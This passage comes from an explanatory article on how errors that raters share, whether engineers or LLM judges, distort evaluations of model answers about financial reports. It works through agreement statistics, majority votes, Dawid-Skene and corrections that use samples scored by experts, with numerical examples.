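The model correctly estimates that the third engineer is stricter than the other two, but this makes the engineer look strict even though an analyst would be stricter still. The leniency that all three share, 0.8 on average, doesn't appear in the estimated severities and makes the estimated quality of every answer 0.8 too high. Adding engineers or answers wouldn't fix this, but an analyst who scored some of the same answers could provide the missing reference point.

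The same caution applies to comparisons between human raters and LLM judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one Rasch model to human ratings of summaries and another to LLM judges' ratings. If each group's severities sum to zero, a severity of zero only means average for that group, so one group could still be much stricter than the other.

The model also assumes that a rater is equally strict with every output. An engineer who is strict about arithmetic but accepts any accounting claim doesn't fit that assumption. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, treats a poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept itself, rather than something to remove by adjusting the model. Poor fit might therefore help identify an engineer whose blind spots differ from the rest of the panel's, but it won't reveal blind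 spots that all the engineers share.

### What expert rubrics leave out

An item-specific rubric contains only the expert knowledge its author thought to write down, and the author may not foresee every valid answer. For example, if part of Halden's 2% growth came from buying a competitor, its organic growth might be only 1%. An answer that gives 1% and clearly labels it as organic growth could be valid. An analyst would recognize this, but an engineer who sees "about 2%" in the rubric would probably mark it wrong.

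In the rubrics that Lee and colleagues generate, each legitimate definition can have its own accepted value, and an answer must be consistent with the definition it uses. This helps only with definitions found while the rubric is being written. *RubricBench* kept model answers from its rubric writers so that the answers could not influence their criteria. This is a good safeguard against bias, but it gives the writers fewer chances to discover an unexpected solution. In one case, both answers met every item in the rubric, so it could not help a rater choose between them.

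Rubrics for financial questions also depend on when they were written and whose standards they apply. A new filing can change the correct figure. Lee and colleagues point out that financial institutions differ in what they consider material, which evidence they permit and how they define risk. An expert's rubric adopts one of these standards, often without stating it, and a rater who doesn't know the alternatives can't tell that the expert made a choice.

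Experts may apply some standards out of habit without writing them into the rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with human raters. On six of the seven datasets that mainly used graded scales, all three judges gave lower scores on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unwritten rating conventions could explain this. For instance, people who mark language learners' essays may overlook small slips that a literal reading of the rubric would penalize. The wording of the rubrics may also account for part of the gap, because the judges read reworded versions while the people had used the original instructions.

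Finally, Lee and colleagues found confirmed errors in some of the expert rubrics they studied. Three in-house analysts compared expert and automatically generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which, and each preferred the generated ones overall. An error in a rubric may do more damage than an error by one rater, because everyone who follows the rubric will repeat it.

Raters can catch some of these problems if they have a way to report them. The *SCICONVBENCH* annotator, for example, marked five cases where the rubric was ambiguous. But raters can report an unfairly rejected answer only if they suspect it might be right, and non-specialists will often have no reason to. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read at least some of the answers that lost points for not matching the rubric.

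## Why agreement and averaging do not remove an error that raters share

When all raters make the same mistake, agreement statistics can't detect it and averaging can't reduce it, whether it comes from a faulty rubric or from missing knowledge. Splitting a rating into its parts shows why.

### The parts of a rating

Suppose five engineers score the same answers about company reports. The score that output $i$ gets from rater $j$ is

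$$Y_{ij} = q_i + b + h_i + r_j + e_{ij}$$

- $q_i$ is the true quality of the output, meaning the score it deserves.
- $b$ is the constant panel bias. If the engineers are on average 0.3 points too generous about accuracy, $b$ is 0.3.
- $h_i$ is the shared error on this particular output, which averages zero over all outputs. It is positive if all five engineers miss that an answer gives the Water division's revenue as Halden's, and negative if they all mistake a genuine tax benefit for an error.
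- $r_j$ is the rater's severity compared with the rest of the panel.
- $e_{ij}$ is random error.

Missing knowledge is only one source of $b$ and $h_i$. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how developers use human feedback, warns that annotators who all agree "may all be mistaken", for instance because vague instructions led them to judge a slightly different task. The material being rated can also mislead a panel. Caban argues that if raters score AI agents' conversations with simulated users who behave unlike real ones, their agreement reflects the distortion in those conversations.

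Now compare two raters' scores for the same output:

$$Y_{ij} - Y_{ik} = (r_j - r_k) + (e_{ij} - e_{ik})$$

Both $b$ and $h_i$ have dropped out, because both raters made those errors. Disagreement within a panel therefore contains no trace of them. Comparing one rater's scores for two different outputs gives

$$Y_{ij} - Y_{lj} = (q_i - q_l) + (h_i - h_l) + (e_{ij} - e_{lj})$$

The constant bias cancels out again. The shared errors remain, but they appear only in combination with true quality, so no comparison of ratings in the table can separate the two.

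This changes the meaning of the intraclass correlation. Its formula has a variance $\sigma_s^2$ for how much the outputs' scores differ, and that variance includes the shared errors. If they are unrelated to true quality,

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_h^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

James describes the ICC as the share of variance that comes from "true differences between items". That is correct only if $\sigma_h^2$ is zero. Otherwise the numerator also includes shared mistakes, and larger ones produce a higher ICC.

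The formula has no term for the constant bias. If the engineers scored every answer exactly one point higher than an analyst would have, subtracting one point from every cell of the table would correct the scores, but kappa, alpha and the ICC would not change. On a real scale that stops at 5, a large bias can push many scores up to the maximum, which changes the coefficients. But excellent answers could equally produce a table full of 5s.

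### Two panels of five

Suppose two panels of five raters score every output. In both, true quality has a variance of 0.5, rater severity 0.1 and random error 0.4. Raters in the first panel share no errors, while those in the second share errors that have a variance of 0.5 and are unrelated to true quality.

The single-rater ICC is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.50$ for the first panel and $1.0/(1.0 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.67$ for the second, so the panel with the additional error looks more reliable.

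The correlation between the average of $k$ raters and true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}}$$

Severity does not appear in the formula because each rater scores every output. With five raters, the correlation is $\sqrt{0.5/0.58} = 0.93$ for the first panel and $\sqrt{0.5/1.08} = 0.68$ for the second. Adding raters shrinks only the last term under the root. Even with unlimited raters, the second panel's correlation could not exceed $\sqrt{0.5/1.0} = 0.71$, which is lower than the 0.75 for a single rater from the first panel.

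Shared errors don't always raise the ICC. Raters who miss mistakes will overrate bad answers more than good ones, which makes $h_i$ negatively related to quality. The last column below shows a third panel, in which the correlation between shared error and quality is −0.5:

| | No shared error | Unrelated shared error | Bad answers overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
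| ICC(2,1), one rater | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| ICC(2,5), average of five | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of five-rater average with true quality | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Same correlation, unlimited raters | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The first and third panels have identical ICCs because all the variance components that a researcher can estimate from the ratings are the same for both. Yet one panel's average reflects quality very accurately and the other's reflects it poorly, and a researcher who has only the ratings can't tell which panel produced them.

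Adding raters to the second panel does little to reduce the error in each score either. If the panel also overrates everything by 0.3 points, its five-rater averages are typically off by $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.5 + 0.5/5} = 0.83$ points. With fifty raters, the averages are still typically off by 0.77 points.

### Majority votes

When raters label answers as accurate or inaccurate, researchers often take a majority vote. The usual justification is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

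The same mathematics works in reverse when voters are usually wrong. A rater who tosses a coin is right half the time, but a misleading clue, such as the $840 million in Halden's report, can push accuracy below that. Suppose each rater is right 40% of the time on such hard answers. A majority of five is right if three, four or five raters are:

$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 = 0.32$$

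For fifteen raters, the same calculation gives 21%. The damage is easy to miss if most answers are easy. The last column assumes that a fifth of the answers are hard:

| Raters | Majority right, easy answers | Majority right, hard answers | Majority right, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 82% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 21% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Moving from one rater to fifteen would raise overall accuracy by 12 points but cut accuracy on the hard answers by almost half. Harvey and colleagues note that annotation teams often treat the majority's label as a "silver label", a substitute for the truth. For the hard answers here, the silver label from fifteen raters would be wrong 79% of the time.

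*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken real panels, although the judges were LLMs. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted a label as correct if it was the most common choice among 100 people.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the models had the same individual accuracies but made their errors independently. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. The expected rate with independent errors is about 0.02%.

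Kohli summarizes this as an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The formula also applies to scores. In the second panel of five raters above, the correlation between two raters' errors across outputs is $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$, so the five are equivalent to about 1.6 independent raters.

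People did better than the models by this measure. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This is probably too optimistic for specialist subjects, because the task needs only ordinary understanding of language. The majority also defined the correct label, so any mistake that most people made counted as correct, and the estimate leaves out the errors that would matter most in a panel of engineers.

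### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives every rater equal weight. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a method that estimates each rater's accuracy from the labels alone and gives more weight to accurate raters.

Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyze a simple version for two labels, in which rater $j$ is right with probability $p_j$ on every item. The calculation can start from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps. First, it estimates $p_j$ as the share of items on which rater $j$ matches the provisional labels. Then it updates the labels with the log-odds

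$$L_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\,\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if rater $j$ called item $i$ accurate and −1 if not. A positive total means that the item is probably accurate. (The full algorithm works with probabilities rather than fixed labels.) The steps repeat until the results settle.

Gao and Zhou prove that the method can find a few perfect raters among a large crowd who guess at random, even when the perfect raters are so rare that a majority vote is little better than chance. Agreement is a good sign of accuracy here because the perfect raters always agree with one another and the guessers do not.

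That reasoning depends on the assumption, explained in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. The model also assumes that an item affects a rater's behavior only through its true label, so no accurate answer is harder to recognize than another.

Suppose four engineers and one accountant label 100 answers. In 20 of them, a division's figure appears as the whole company's. All four engineers call these answers accurate, and the accountant calls them inaccurate. Each of the five raters also mislabels five of the other 80 answers, never the same ones. The majority vote is then right on those 80 and wrong on the 20, and the first step produces these estimates:

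| | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each engineer | 75% | 95% |
| The accountant | 95% | 75% |

The method rates the engineers as more accurate than the accountant, when the reverse is true. In the second step, each engineer's vote gets a weight of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ and the accountant's gets 1.10. For the 20 disputed answers, this gives odds of more than 43,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong label, and later rounds do not change the result. If errors were independent, four raters would be very unlikely to make the same 20 mistakes, so the model attributes the mistakes to the accountant.

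Gao and Zhou describe a related failure that doesn't require shared errors. Half the raters are good at one type of item and guess on the other, while the rest have the opposite strengths. If one type is much more common, the method gives most weight to the raters who are good at it, and applies the same weights to the rare type, where those raters are guessing. A majority vote does better in this case because the guesses tend to cancel out. In a financial evaluation, engineers could earn high weights by checking many simple figures and then outvote the accountants on the few questions about accounting. If the engineers also shared a misconception, a majority vote could fail as well.

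In Kohli's experiments, the Dawid-Skene method was about as accurate as the majority vote. It was right on 70.7% of the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote, and on 89.5% of another dataset, compared with 88.7%.

Medical researchers have studied the same problem because they use similar models to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests may make the same errors because they measure the same substance in the blood or because they all miss mild cases. Engineers who all search the report for a number resemble tests that measure the same substance. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated accuracies but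 was still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

Some newer models allow for related errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes models that add terms for particular combinations of tests, or for an unobserved characteristic of the patient that affects several tests. These models can help if only some raters share an error and the researcher knows which ones. If all raters share the error, the researcher can't separate it from the truth using the labels alone without further assumptions.

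### Disagreement with a pattern

When raters only partly share an error, some disagreement remains, but an agreement coefficient doesn't show whether that disagreement is random. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested how this matters for programs trained on people's labels. Researchers in their field widely regarded a coefficient of 0.8 as proof that labels were good enough.

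Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items so that they would have the correct labels, which are normally unknown. Each item had one of five labels, and one of its features helped predict the correct one. They then simulated a rater who made errors, either at random or by overusing the least common label. They varied the number of errors to cover kappas from 0 to 1, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items, and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the rater's labels and the correct ones.

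Random mistakes did surprisingly little harm because they contained no pattern for the network to learn. The network was better than it appeared, since some of its correct predictions counted as wrong when the rater's label was wrong.

When raters overused a label, the network learned to overuse it too. When kappa was low, the network's measured performance was too high because the test labels contained the same mistake as the training labels. This happened below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature predicted the correct label very well, but the threshold could be above 0.8 when the feature predicted it weakly. Random errors at the same kappa made the measured performance too low.

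An LLM judge that has learned the engineers' mistakes would likewise score well when developers compare it with more ratings from the same engineers.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two raters disagree. If the disagreements are random, one rater's label should not help predict the other's. If one rater keeps choosing "yes/no question" where the other chooses "rhetorical question", the labels will be related. Reidsma and Carletta caution that the test can miss patterns, especially in small samples. It also can't detect a mistake that both raters make on the same items, because it leaves out the items on which they agree.

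Their simulation understates this danger, because overusing a label lowered kappa in it, which gave a researcher some warning. When two raters misuse a label on exactly the same items, their kappa can still be 1.

### When bias cancels between two models

Many evaluations need only a ranking of models, and a biased panel can sometimes provide one. Averaging over many outputs reduces the errors specific to single outputs. If $h_i$ has a variance of 0.5 and is independent between outputs, its average over 100 outputs typically differs from zero by only 0.07 points. What remains is each model's true average $Q$ plus the average bias $B$ in the ratings of that model's answers:

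$$\bar Y_A - \bar Y_B = (Q_A - Q_B) + (B_A - B_B)$$

If the bias is the same for both models, it cancels. If it differs, the ranking may be wrong:

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average for accuracy | 3.6 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| Raters overrate both models by 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | +0.2 |
| Raters overrate A by 0.3 and B by 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | −0.2 |

In the second row, the order is right but both scores are too high. That would matter if a developer released any model that averaged at least 3.8, because both models would pass when neither should.

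The third row could arise if model B writes more assertively, a difference like that between the confident and cautious answers Hosking and colleagues tested. The ranking reverses whenever bias favors the worse model by more than the true difference in quality. Rankings are therefore easiest to get wrong when the models are both good and close in quality.

Collecting more data makes the wrong result look more certain. Suppose both models answer the same questions, and the difference between their scores on a question has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 questions, model B's false lead of 0.2 is two standard errors. With 400 questions, the same lead is four standard errors, and few readers would doubt that B is better.

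Raters who miss the same share of each model's errors may still inflate the two scores by different amounts. Suppose 10% of model A's answers and 20% of model B's contain a serious error, and raters catch half of the errors in each. They will mark 5% of A's answers and 10% of B's as wrong, which ranks the models correctly but halves the gap between them. If raters instead catch 60% of the errors in A's cautious answers but only 20% in B's assertive ones, they will mark 6% of A's answers and 4% of B's as wrong, and B will appear more accurate.

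Agreement can be high in all of these cases, because the five raters could catch and miss exactly the same errors. A high alpha is therefore no evidence that the bias cancels. Having the same people rate both models removes differences in severity between raters, but it doesn't guarantee that the bias cancels either, because a rater can still be misled more easily by one model than by the other.

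### What reliability statistics do achieve

Reliability statistics are still useful because they measure random error well. They help researchers decide how many raters they need, and they can reveal a careless rater, a harsh rater or a vague criterion.

They also limit how valid the ratings can be. When every rater scores every output, the correlation between the panel's average and true quality can't exceed the square root of that average's reliability:

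$$\text{correlation with true quality} \leq \sqrt{\text{ICC}(3,k)}$$

The first panel of five reaches its limit of 0.93 because its raters share no errors. The second panel's limit is 0.96, but its actual correlation is only 0.68. High reliability is therefore necessary for high validity but not sufficient. The average of the five engineers' scores in Mohsin's study had a reliability of at most about 0.40, so even without any shared bias, its correlation with the true quality of a model's answers on different filings would be no more than about 0.6.

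Mohsin argues that combining ratings ensures that differences between models reflect "systematic trends in human judgments" rather than individual preferences. Averaging does reduce the effect of individual preferences, but if all five engineers tended to trust detailed answers, that would also be a systematic trend, and averaging would preserve it.

Measures of reliability do not reduce any bias that the engineers share, contrary to Mohsin's other claim, that they "reduce, although fail to remove" the bias from the raters' backgrounds. Calculating alpha does not change any scores, and neither alpha nor the ICC contains the information needed to correct them.

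Mohsin can be read more generously, since the same passage mentions that the raters trained on a standardized rubric. That training could reduce the bias if the rubric supplied the financial knowledge they lacked, but then the reduction would come from the rubric, not from agreement or averaging. Researchers can also use a reliability statistic to detect and correct a bias that only some raters have, because such a bias shows up as disagreement.

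How much bias shows up as disagreement depends on who is on the panel. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying the biases they share, and the same applies to five engineers. If an accountant joined them and rejected the answers that gave a division's revenue as the company's, agreement would fall. The engineers' scores would be just as accurate as before, but their shared mistake would appear as disagreement that the researchers could investigate.

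## Measuring and correcting the bias with expert ratings

Adding an accountant to a panel of engineers can reveal a mistake that the engineers share. To estimate how much the mistake distorts a model's score, researchers can have domain experts score a random sample of the outputs that the engineers scored. The average difference between the two groups' scores on that sample estimates the engineers' bias, and researchers can use it to correct the engineers' average.

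### A random sample that both groups score

Suppose engineers score 1,050 answers about company reports for accuracy. The researchers pick 100 of these answers at random and give them to financial analysts, who use the same questions, scale and rubric and have access to the full reports. At least two analysts score each answer independently, so the researchers can measure how much the analysts disagree. The average of their scores is the expert score.

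The sample has to be random, because a sample of disputed answers would leave out the mistakes that all the engineers share. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls random selection "not optional" when researchers use human ratings to correct an LLM judge. Two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed also stressed that unrepresentative expert labels will consistently miss problems.

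The analysts shouldn't see the engineers' scores. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had people check an LLM judge's work on a form that displayed the judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls their labels toward the verdict. Analysts who saw the engineers' scores would probably move toward them too, which would make the gap between the two groups look too small.

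Calibration should also exclude the 100 answers. If the engineers had already discussed these answers with an analyst, they would score them more accurately than the other 950. Arawjo likewise advises adjusting an LLM judge on one set of outputs and measuring its errors on another.

Finance researchers already use random expert checks. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM judge choose the best of three candidate solutions to each of 800 financial queries. Four financial experts then made their own choices for a random 100 of these queries and agreed closely with the judge (kappa 0.89). This supports the judge's choices, but it is weak evidence for the scores from 1 to 5 that an LLM judge later gave to 13 models, because scoring is a different task.

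### The difference estimator

The corrected average is the engineers' average on the remaining outputs plus the average gap on the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(E_j - R_j)$$

$R$ is the engineers' score for an output and $E$ is the experts' score. $N$ is the number of outputs that only the engineers scored, and $n$ is the number that both groups scored. The standard error is

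$$\sqrt{\frac{s_R^2}{N} + \frac{s_{E-R}^2}{n}},$$

where $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the engineers' scores and $s_{E-R}$ is the standard deviation of the gaps.

Suppose the engineers' scores average 4.10 on the 950 remaining answers, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On the other 100, the analysts' scores are on average 0.40 points lower than the engineers', and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The corrected average is $4.10 - 0.40 = 3.70$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.49/950 + 0.64/100} = 0.083$ and a 95% interval from 3.54 to 3.86. The engineers' scores alone would have given a much narrower interval, from 4.06 to 4.14, but centered on a biased estimate.

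The researchers could also ignore the engineers' scores and average the analysts' 100 scores. If these have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of their mean is 0.090. The engineers' 950 other scores therefore reduce the standard error by only about 8%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues generalized this method to many other statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They developed it for machine-learning predictions, such as predicted protein structures, and note that for a simple average it is the "difference estimator" long known in survey research. The method doesn't depend on how the predictions are made, so engineers' scores can serve as predictions of experts' scores.

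A small change makes the method safer when the two groups' scores are only weakly related. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a version with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar E_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar R_{\text{rest}} - \bar R_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose the engineers averaged 4.00 on the sample and 4.10 on the rest. The sampled answers were probably a little worse than the others, so the analysts' average of 3.60 is probably a little too low for the whole set. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula adds the full difference of 0.10 and gives 3.70, as before. With $\lambda = 0$, it leaves out the engineers' ratings and gives 3.60. The estimate is most precise here with $\lambda = 0.61$, which gives 3.66.

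How much the engineers' scores help depends on their correlation with the analysts' scores, which is 0.52 in this example. The table keeps everything else the same:

| Correlation | Standard error, $\lambda = 1$ | Standard error, best weight | Expert-scored outputs needed for the same precision without engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 104 |
| 0.52 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 133 |
| 0.80 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 238 |

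At a correlation of 0.20, the unweighted correction is less precise than the analysts' scores alone. The last column comes from a formula that Arawjo recommends for planning a study:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{n+N}\right)}$$

Arawjo suggests, based on simulations, that an LLM judge is worth using if the squared correlation $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. The $\rho^2$ of 0.27 in the example falls between these thresholds.

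The bar should be higher for engineers than for an LLM judge, because engineers cost more. In the example, having engineers score 1,050 answers is worth as much as having the analysts score another 33. Paying for those 33 would be cheaper unless analysts cost about 30 times as much per answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) raises the same question about simulated survey participants, asking whether researchers with enough human responses to estimate the bias reliably could use those responses alone. If the engineers have already finished scoring, using their scores costs nothing more.

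Correcting the average doesn't make individual scores accurate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted LLM judges' scores to match workers' ratings, which reduced the average bias almost to zero. But using a constant score instead of the judges' scores did about as well, and the best adjusted scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Combining judge scores with a small set of worker ratings didn't consistently improve precision either. If the engineers' scores are similarly uninformative, the correction can give a sound average for a model but can't identify its bad answers.

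### A separate gap for each model and criterion

Subtracting one overall gap from every model can't correct a ranking, because it leaves the differences between models unchanged. Take the earlier example in which raters overrate model A by 0.3 points and model B by 0.7:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' average | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Minus the overall gap of 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Minus each model's own gap | 3.6 | 3.4 |

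Model A correctly ranks first only when we correct with the separate gaps. Criteria also need separate gaps, because engineers may score conciseness much as analysts do but still score accuracy far too generously. In *Beyond Turing Test*, for example, the gap between amateur and expert investors differed between qualities.

Separate gaps need more expert ratings. To estimate a gap to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, researchers need about

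$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s_{E-R}}{m}\right)^2$$

outputs. With a standard deviation of 0.8, that is 62 outputs for a margin of 0.2 points and 246 for a margin of 0.1. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-scored outputs for each model or other condition, but here 30 would leave a margin of 0.29.

If the 100 sampled answers came equally from five models, the margin for each model's 20 answers would be 0.35, far too imprecise for a comparison as close as Mohsin's, where Gemini led Claude on accuracy by 0.11 points. If the two models' gaps varied independently, estimating the difference between those gaps to within 0.11 points would take about 400 answers from each model. Each model wrote only 210, so the analysts would have to score them all.

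To compare two models, it usually helps to have experts score both models' answers to the same questions. Researchers can then apply the estimator directly to the differences between the models' scores. Gao and colleagues tested this on six sets of machine translations and found that using the same source texts for both systems was generally more efficient. The share of expert ratings that non-specialist scores can save is roughly the squared correlation between the experts' and non-specialists' score differences. A squared correlation of 0.4 would mean about 40% fewer expert ratings for the same precision.

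### Correcting yes-or-no labels

When raters label answers as accurate or inaccurate, researchers can use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of accurate answers that raters call accurate, and specificity is the share of inaccurate answers that they call inaccurate. If raters call a share $p$ of all answers accurate, the corrected share is

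$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose engineers call 88% of answers accurate. Analysts check 100 of the answers and find 80 accurate. The engineers called 76 of those 80 accurate, a sensitivity of 0.95, and 8 of the other 20 inaccurate, a specificity of 0.40. The corrected share of accurate answers is $(0.88 + 0.40 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.40 - 1) = 0.28/0.35 = 80\%$.

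This estimate is fragile because the denominator is small. It would have been 72% if the engineers had caught 6 of the 20 inaccurate answers, and 84% if they had caught 10. The problem is more extreme in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where one specificity was estimated from only three labels and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The correction works better when raters make few errors and experts have labeled many examples of each class. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The judge was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the correction's denominator was 0.84. The researchers still had to assume that these error rates held for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

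*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. In the engineers' example, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The analysts' labels alone also give an estimate of 80%, but with a standard error of 4 points, so the correction is less precise here than ignoring the engineers' labels. The correction uses the analysts' labels only to estimate the engineers' error rates, although the same random sample also provides a direct estimate of the share of accurate answers. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), prediction-powered inference is the more efficient method for yes-or-no labels.

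Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 expert-labeled items are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This example is a poor guide for most studies because its estimated accuracy is exactly 0% and the method discards the part of the interval below zero. With the same error rates and an estimated accuracy of 67%, their formula requires about 540 items.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also differ between the models it rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One LLM judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference was close to zero,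 but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate expert samples correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

Correcting each condition's scores separately may leave a comparison between conditions undecided. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference of 11.3 points between two conditions in automatic scores. Separate correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which includes zero.

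### Answers with known errors

The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when the expert-labeled answers contain a different share of errors from the main set. Good models make few errors, so a random sample may contain too few to measure specificity. Researchers can instead add answers already known to be right or wrong to the raters' queue, for example 100 that an accountant has verified and 100 into which the accountant has inserted an error. The correction remains valid with this artificial mix if the raters' error rates are the same as on real answers.

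That condition is hard to guarantee. Suppose engineers catch 70% of the inserted errors but only 40% of the real ones. In the example above, the corrected share would be $0.58/0.65 = 89\%$, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 88%. The accountant should therefore copy mistakes that models have made, such as giving a division's revenue as the whole company's. Some experts should still score a random sample of real answers.

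Even without the correction, known-answer items show which kinds of error the raters miss, including those that every rater misses. Researchers can also reuse the items to compare panels or to check whether a new rubric improves accuracy.

### Testing whether an LLM judge can replace a rater

If engineers miss many errors, researchers may want to use an LLM judge instead. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether to do so. The test needs at least three human raters and roughly 50 to 100 outputs.

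The researchers set one rater aside and check, for each output, whether the LLM or that rater agrees more closely with the remaining raters. Ties count for both. If $\rho^{\text{LLM}}$ and $\rho^{\text{rater}}$ are the shares of outputs on which each does at least as well as the other, the LLM beats the rater if

$$\rho^{\text{LLM}} > \rho^{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin. They repeat this for every rater, and the LLM passes if it beats at least half of them. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.

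The result depends heavily on this allowance. Across ten datasets and several now-outdated models, nearly every LLM passed with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly every one failed below 0.05. Results also varied by criterion. When rating images of skin lesions, all the tested LLMs passed on color but struggled with shape.

The test treats the other raters as the standard, which is a more serious problem for non-specialist panels. Suppose three engineers label 100 answers. All three miss the same 20 errors, and each also mislabels five answers that the other two label correctly. Judged against the other two engineers' labels, an LLM that labels every answer correctly does at least as well as the third engineer on 80% of the answers, while that engineer does at least as well as the LLM on 95%. The LLM therefore fails at all three suggested allowances. An LLM that always repeats the engineers'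 majority vote passes easily, although it gets 20 answers wrong.

Calderon and colleagues recommend expert raters wherever possible. They also describe a version of their method for studies with only one expert, which treats the expert's labels as the standard and compares how closely the LLM and non-experts match them. This version suits a financial evaluation much better because it tests whether the LLM's labels or an engineer's are closer to an analyst's.

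An LLM judge that passes still needs the correction. In Arawjo's simulations, researchers who relied on a judge's raw scores often found differences that did not exist. For scores from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when weighted kappa or the ICC between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range many papers would call excellent. A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random error, so even a small difference in bias between two models looks statistically significant. The same reasoning applies to engineers whose ratings agree closely with those of analysts.

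### Errors in labels that researchers already use

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested how much faulty human labels can distort a comparison of models. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets in which people had labeled whether a text was consistent with its source. A group of LLMs relabeled the examples. When the LLMs' label differed from the original, two of the authors reviewed the example without seeing either label.

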